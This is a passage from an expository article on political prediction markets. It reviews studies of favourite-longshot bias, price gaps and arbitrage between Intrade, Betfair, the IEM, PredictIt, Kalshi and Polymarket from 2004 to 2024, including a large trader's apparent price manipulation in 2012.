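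The 74 races were not independent either, because a national swing affects many states at once, so Rothschild treats the standard errors as a lower bound. The comparison left out another twelve races because they had almost no trading. Eleven were for the Senate, and most were probably foregone conclusions, but a poll-based model could still forecast them when Intrade could not. The test also used only Intrade prices, so it does not show that IEM prices would beat corrected polls.

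### Later tests

Rothschild's 2015 paper extended the comparison to 202 state races between 2004 and 2010. Corrected Intrade prices were more accurate than corrected polls at some points early in the campaign, but the two were very similar after Labor Day. Contrary to the earlier suggestion that a forecaster could ignore the polls, both prices and polls added useful information. In the best combination on election day, the coefficient was 0.726 for prices and 0.645 for polls, both significant.

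Rothschild published the model before the 2012 election, so that year was a real test of it. The market forecast averaged Intrade and Betfair prices where both were available. Polls had the lower error for about 30 days early in the campaign, and markets had the lower error for about 45 days from late summer.

Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, combined election-eve prices from a Wall Street betting market, London bookmakers, the IEM, TradeSports and Intrade to cover 16 presidential elections between 1936 and 2008. Once they accounted for polls from the final week, market prices added nothing to a forecast of the national vote.

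Erikson and Wlezien's result conflicts with Rothschild's findings less than it seems to. Rothschild found the clearest advantage for markets months before the vote, while Erikson and Wlezien looked only at election eve. They also used winner-takes-all prices to predict vote shares. A contract on a candidate who is certain to win trades near $1 whether the expected margin is 5 points or 20, so its price is a poor guide to the margin. Rothschild likewise found in 2015 that prices added almost nothing to polls in forecasting vote shares on election day.

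### Does one correction fit every market?

The best multiplier for Intrade in 2008 alone would have been 2.72, not 1.64. It would have turned a price of 0.60 into about 0.75 and a price of 0.85 into more than 0.99. Either the bias varies between elections or one year's races are too closely linked to measure it well. Rothschild's estimate using data from 2004 to 2010 was 1.67, close to the original 1.64.

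Page and Clemen provide separate evidence from 1,787 Intrade markets that lasted about a month or longer, most of them on sport. Events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4 percent of the time overall and 92.8 percent of the time in political markets. The 1.64 correction turns a price of 80 cents into a probability of 92 percent, so it fits the political markets well but is too large for the rest. Page and Clemen suggest that manipulation could explain the stronger bias in politics, but they did not test this. Trading volume had no significant effect on the bias.

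Page and Clemen also found more bias when a market had over 100 days left to run, as they would expect if tied-up money causes the bias. But Rothschild found that the best multiplier stayed near 1.64 for most of the last 130 days. Page and Clemen's estimated effect of time is small over such a period, so Rothschild's 202 races may be too few to detect it.

In principle, traders could profit from the bias until it disappeared. In the later half of Page and Clemen's data, buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every contract below it returned an average of 9.55 percent. But a trader who discounted future money at 25 percent a year would have gained nothing. Intrade paid interest only on balances above $20,000, so most customers earned no interest on the money they had committed.

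The bias also exists on Kalshi, the federally licensed US exchange. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) analysed more than 300,000 prices from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money, while buyers of those above 50 cents made small profits. All the prices came from the last ten days before a market closed, so having money tied up until then can explain little of this. Their model reproduces the pattern if traders slightly overestimate small probabilities, for example by treating a 15 percent chance as about 18 percent.

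Even so, the Intrade correction would probably make Kalshi's political forecasts worse. The tendency for returns to rise with price was not statistically significant in politics, and it was weaker across all categories in 2025 than in 2024. Based on the line Bürgi and colleagues fitted to political contracts, contracts priced at 85 cents won about 85 percent of the time, and the correction would need a win rate of 90 percent to improve the forecast.

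The same caution applies to the IEM. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Berg and Rietz that found no favourite-longshot bias there, and Vaughan Williams and Reade's regressions suggest that the IEM overpriced favourites. Erikson and Wlezien found the opposite, but they studied only four presidential elections. If the IEM has no such bias, multiplying by 1.64 would make its prices overconfident.

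## Why did the same bet trade at different prices on different exchanges?

Early evidence suggested that arbitrage kept prices on different exchanges close together. During California's 2003 recall election, TradeSports and another online exchange, World Sports Exchange, both listed a contract that paid $100 if Arnold Schwarzenegger became governor. In their 2004 survey, Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared the two exchanges' bids and asks at four-hour intervals. Prices on both exchanges varied widely but moved together, and the bid on one was almost never above the ask on the other.

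This test allows small price differences. Suppose one exchange has a bid of 60 and an ask of 64, and the other has a bid of 63 and an ask of 67. The midpoints are 3 points apart, but a trader who buys at 64 on the first exchange and sells at 63 on the second loses money.

### The 2008 election

In *Arbitrage Trade in Prediction Markets*, Bergfjord, Kildal and colleagues studied five contracts on the 2008 presidential election, each listed in two marketplaces with customers of different nationalities. They found arbitrage opportunities were rare and hard to exploit. They suggest the few they found came from differences in political opinion between the United States and other countries.

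Rothschild and Pennock report that in 2008 Betfair's prices implied a better chance for Barack Obama than Intrade's did. The gap was about as large as in 2012 and lasted until mid-October. Prices plotted by Vaughan Williams and Reade also show a closer race on Intrade than on Betfair or the IEM. However, the IEM's contract paid on the popular vote, so only Intrade and Betfair clearly offered the same bet.

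The two accounts probably describe different pairs of exchanges. *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets* (Stershic and Gujral, 2020) lists a paper by Kildal and co-authors, apparently this one, as a comparison of Intrade with iPredict, a New Zealand exchange. If so, the Kildal paper does not show that Intrade's prices agreed with Betfair's.

### The gap between Intrade and Betfair in 2012

At 4 p.m. Eastern Time on 3 October 2012, a trader could buy a contract on Mitt Romney for 19.6 cents on Betfair and sell one for 29.8 cents on Intrade. The sale required a deposit of 70.2 cents to cover a Romney win, so the trader had to commit 89.8 cents across both trades. The table shows the result per $1 contract, assuming Betfair's top commission rate of 5 percent.

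| | Obama wins ($) | Romney wins ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Romney contract bought on Betfair | −0.196 | +0.804 |
| Betfair's commission | 0 | −0.040 |
| Romney contract sold on Intrade | +0.298 | −0.702 |
| Profit | +0.102 | +0.062 |

The return over about five weeks was therefore 11.4 percent if Obama won and 6.9 percent if Romney won. Intrade's $5 monthly fee made the trade much less attractive on a small scale. On 100 contracts, one month's fee would take about half the profit if Obama won and four-fifths if Romney won.

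The price gap lasted for months and affected several contracts. Rothschild and Pennock examined ten heavily traded contracts on the Republican nomination, five state primaries and the presidency, and found mismatched prices in all of them. Some differences went back to March 2011. In daily records for 2012, Betfair's bid for Obama was above Intrade's ask on all but two days, both at the start of the year. The two Obama prices were more than 5 points apart on 64 of the last 85 days of the campaign. The gap peaked at over 23 points at 8:05 p.m. on election day.

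To check that these prices were real, Rothschild and Pennock traded on them for eight days. Each day they chose at random which of two sets of contracts to trade and when, and bought matching amounts on the two exchanges. They started just above the best bid and raised their offer by a tenth of a cent at a time until someone sold to them. They invested $3,686 and earned 6.38 percent after fees, or about $235, over three months.

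The trial also revealed a willingness to trade that the order books did not show. On Intrade, there was room for a price between the bid and the ask on six of the eight occasions, and on four of those Rothschild and Pennock bought below the ask. On two others they bought more shares at the ask than the book listed, and the quantity on offer recovered within minutes. People or trading programs were evidently watching and waiting to respond. Waiting can be sensible, because someone with newer information can take advantage of an offer left in the book.

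Rothschild and Pennock estimate that an arbitrageur could have made $15,000 to $20,000 over the last months of the campaign, compared with $1,000 to $5,000 from the visible orders alone. The higher figure assumes a profit of $150 to $200 a day for about 100 days. Their largest single investment, $1,841.80, earned $135.51 and had no lasting effect on the gap, but they made only one trade of that size and could not test what would happen if someone tried to close the gap completely.

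### Why arbitrage did not close the gap

Fees explain only part of the difference. Rothschild and Pennock put the cost of a trade, including the cost of tying up money, at about 3 percent for contracts priced near 50 cents and at most about 6 percent for a small investor. The price gap was regularly above 3 percent and sometimes above 6 percent. It also tended to widen as the election approached, even though arbitrage should have become cheaper because money would be tied up for less time.

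Exchange rates added a risk because Betfair held pounds and Intrade held dollars. A large investor could hedge this risk cheaply with currency futures, but a small one would probably have had to accept it.

The risk that Intrade would fail was a more serious concern, and it did collapse a few months later. In the trade of 3 October, losing the money held on Intrade would hurt the trader only if Obama won, since a Romney win would use up the deposit anyway. If Romney had a 25 percent chance of winning, the expected profit was about 9.2 cents, minus 75 cents multiplied by the chance of losing everything on Intrade. A trader who cared only about average profit should therefore have accepted the trade unless that chance was above about 12 percent. Rothschild and Pennock's audiences in October 2012 considered a collapse possible but unlikely, so the risk might have deterred cautious people, but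 it would not explain why everyone stayed away.

Arbitrage between exchanges also needed far more money than arbitrage within one. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) analysed every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential winner. Because at most one candidate could win, Intrade required only a small deposit from a trader who sold contracts on several candidates. One account used a program to sell all 22 contracts in the market whenever their prices added up to more than the payout. It made $61,871 and never had more than $9,877 at risk. At the return in Rothschild and Pennock's trial, a trader would have needed about $970,000 to earn as much from the price gap between Intrade and Betfair. Large investors had that much, but they may have considered the profit too small to justify the effort.

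Even without arbitrage, traders on one exchange could have learned from prices on the other. Intrade advertised to Americans and Betfair barred them, so their traders may have interpreted the campaign differently, but the two groups were not isolated from each other. During the primaries, the best forecast of Betfair's price put a weight of about 0.6 on Intrade's price 12 hours earlier and 0.4 on Betfair's own. Economists and newspapers publicised the gap in October 2012, but it persisted.

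Many traders may not have been looking for the best price. Rothschild and Sethi found that 87 percent of the accounts that traded Obama or Romney contracts bet on only one side. They attribute much of this to wishful thinking, although a trader who bet only on Obama on Intrade could also have been betting against him on Betfair.

### The trader who backed Romney

One account had an unusually large effect on Intrade's prices. Rothschild and Pennock found that a single trader supplied 35 percent of the money backing Romney there in the last two weeks. The same bets would have been 20 to 25 percent cheaper on Betfair. Rothschild and Sethi, who call this account Trader B, calculate that it lost almost $6.9 million, the largest loss in the market.

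Trader B mostly placed large standing orders. On the afternoon of election day, the order book had bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 percent of their $10 payout, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71 percent. To push Obama's price higher, a trader first had to buy all the contracts on offer at about 70 percent. At 7:30 p.m. that would have cost over $100,000, and traders had no way to send Intrade more money at short notice.

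Over the next 90 minutes, Trader B spent more than $375,000 holding the price on Intrade steady while Obama's price rose on Betfair. The gap peaked during this period. At about 9 p.m. Trader B withdrew, and Intrade's price quickly rose to Betfair's level. When Trader B returned about an hour later, the gap reopened.

This sequence is strong evidence that Trader B caused the gap on election night, but weaker evidence about the rest of the campaign. Trader B held nearly every contract to the end, and the median holding time was about six days, so Trader B did roughly half of the buying in the last week. By then the gap had existed for most of the year.

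Rothschild and Sethi consider several motives:

- **Belief in Romney.** Trader B may have thought that Romney was underpriced. Betfair was cheaper, but it was difficult to use from the United States, so they cannot rule this out.
- **Insurance or profit in the stock market.** In 2004, share prices had risen and fallen with George W. Bush's chances. A similar link in 2012 would have made Romney contracts a hedge for someone betting against shares, or allowed a trader to lift share prices by lifting Romney's. But S&P 500 futures fell slightly during the first debate, when Romney's chances improved, and rose slightly when Obama won. Either strategy would probably have failed, although Trader B might have had a narrower investment to protect.
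- **Political manipulation.** A higher price for Romney might have encouraged donors, volunteers and voters. The loss was small beside the more than $2.6 billion spent on the 2012 presidential race. Trader B also withdrew almost exactly when the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting.

Rothschild and Sethi favour the political explanation, and the timing of the trading on election night supports it. They doubt that the trading achieved any political aim, because Betfair's prices made the anomaly on Intrade easy to spot.

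A later case shows how uncertain such judgments are. In 2024 one trader on Polymarket, an exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, built up a bet on Donald Trump that was reported at more than $30 million. According to Crane and Strumpf, Sethi told the *Wall Street Journal* that manipulation was the likely reason for Polymarket's high Trump price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

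The economist Koleman Strumpf had earlier placed random $500 bets on the IEM, the most one person could invest there, to see how prices would respond. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reported in 2004 that neither these bets nor other known attempts at manipulation had much visible effect on prices beyond a short transition. But a single $500 bet is a very different test from Trader B's repeated orders, which other traders had to keep matching.

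### Do larger markets have better prices?

A larger market should be harder to distort and more attractive to well-informed traders. Tetlock used TradeSports contracts on sports matches and daily stock index levels to test whether this made prices more accurate. Contracts with narrow spreads, deep order books or heavy trading had about as much favourite-longshot bias as the others.

Tetlock also tested whether liquidity helped prices distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Traders may avoid a market when they expect important news, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. Tetlock therefore used changes in liquidity that coincided with activity in unrelated markets. For example, a busy day for basketball could affect the liquidity of a contract on the Dow Jones index. In four of six tests, greater liquidity moved prices closer to 50, making them less informative about the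 outcome. In the other two, the effect was negligible.

Tetlock's explanation is that some people leave offers in the order book without allowing for what better-informed traders know. When news arrives, traders have to fill those offers before the price can move. Trader B's orders had the same effect on a much larger scale. They made Intrade look highly liquid but kept its price from moving.

These results do not show that very thin markets work well. Tetlock left out contracts that had spreads above 10 points or less than $100 of trading. That rule would exclude the IEM's congressional market of January 2026, where the spread was 22.5 points. The contracts also lasted only a day, so traders did not face the long wait for payment that can discourage arbitrage in an election market.

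### Position limits and fees on the IEM and PredictIt

The IEM's small cap did not prevent arbitrage within its own markets. Stershic and Gujral compared the IEM's 2016 nomination markets with PredictIt's, where the cap was higher. Only one candidate can win a nomination, so the prices of all the contracts should add up to about $1. On the IEM, the total rarely stayed above or below $1 for more than a few days. On PredictIt, it was well above $1 for nearly the whole primary season.

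PredictIt's market on the presidency had the same problem. On 6 April 2016, the bids for eight possible winners added up to $1.21. A trader who sold one contract on each would collect $1.21 and pay out at most $1, for an apparent profit of 21 cents. PredictIt, however, charged a fee that the IEM did not. It took 10 percent of the profit on each winning position without deducting the loss on the losing one, which reduced the guaranteed profit to 9.1 cents. If the cheapest contract cost 1 cent, the bids had to total more than $1.11 before selling the whole set guaranteed a profit.

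The caps also limited arbitrage differently. An IEM trader could buy a bundle, sell its contracts for more than $1 in total, and repeat the trade without keeping any of them. A PredictIt trader had to hold positions until selling them or until the market settled, so the $850 cap eventually stopped the arbitrage. The combined prices of related contracts on PredictIt fell sharply in October 2015, when the exchange began to link those contracts and return any deposit above a trader's maximum possible loss.

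Stershic and Gujral conclude that PredictIt's fees and the form of its cap probably caused the mispricing, though they could not separate the effects of these from those of other differences, such as less experienced traders and a limit of 5,000 traders per contract. Their results also concern only prices within each exchange, and low-cost arbitrage inside the IEM does not align its prices with those on Betfair or Intrade.

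### Price gaps in 2024

Clinton and Huang, whose data included the IEM, found that prices for identical contracts diverged across exchanges in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and that arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks. In 2012, the gap between Intrade and Betfair was also widest at the end of the campaign.

Estimates of the gap depend on which companies are compared. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) reports an average spread of 6.2 percentage points across nine platforms, not including the IEM. Six of the nine were bookmakers, and the spread includes the profit margins built into their odds, so it probably overstates how much the platforms disagreed.

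After Crane and Strumpf removed those margins, Trump's average price in the last month of the campaign was 59.5 percent on Polymarket, 2.4 points lower on Kalshi, and one to two points lower on Betfair and at bookmakers. Prices on the large exchanges were closer together than those on Intrade and Betfair had usually been late in the 2012 campaign. PredictIt, with its cap, was the outlier at 53 percent.

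Polymarket and Kalshi offered slightly different bets. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) explains that Polymarket paid when news organisations called the election, while Kalshi paid on who was inaugurated. If a candidate won but died before the inauguration, only Polymarket's contract on that candidate would pay. Each candidate's contract should therefore be worth at least as much on Polymarket as on Kalshi.

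The rule cannot explain the average gap, because a higher price for Trump on Polymarket implies a lower one for Kamala Harris. If the two candidates' prices added up to $1 on each exchange, a trader could buy Harris on Polymarket for 40.5 cents and bet against her on Kalshi for 57.1 cents. The two bets would cost 97.6 cents and pay at least $1, before fees. The annual return on such trades ranged from single digits to several hundred percent, depending on whether the trader could recover the money soon after the election or had to wait for the inauguration. As in 2012, US residents could not legally use Betfair, and traders could not use money held on one exchange as a deposit on another.
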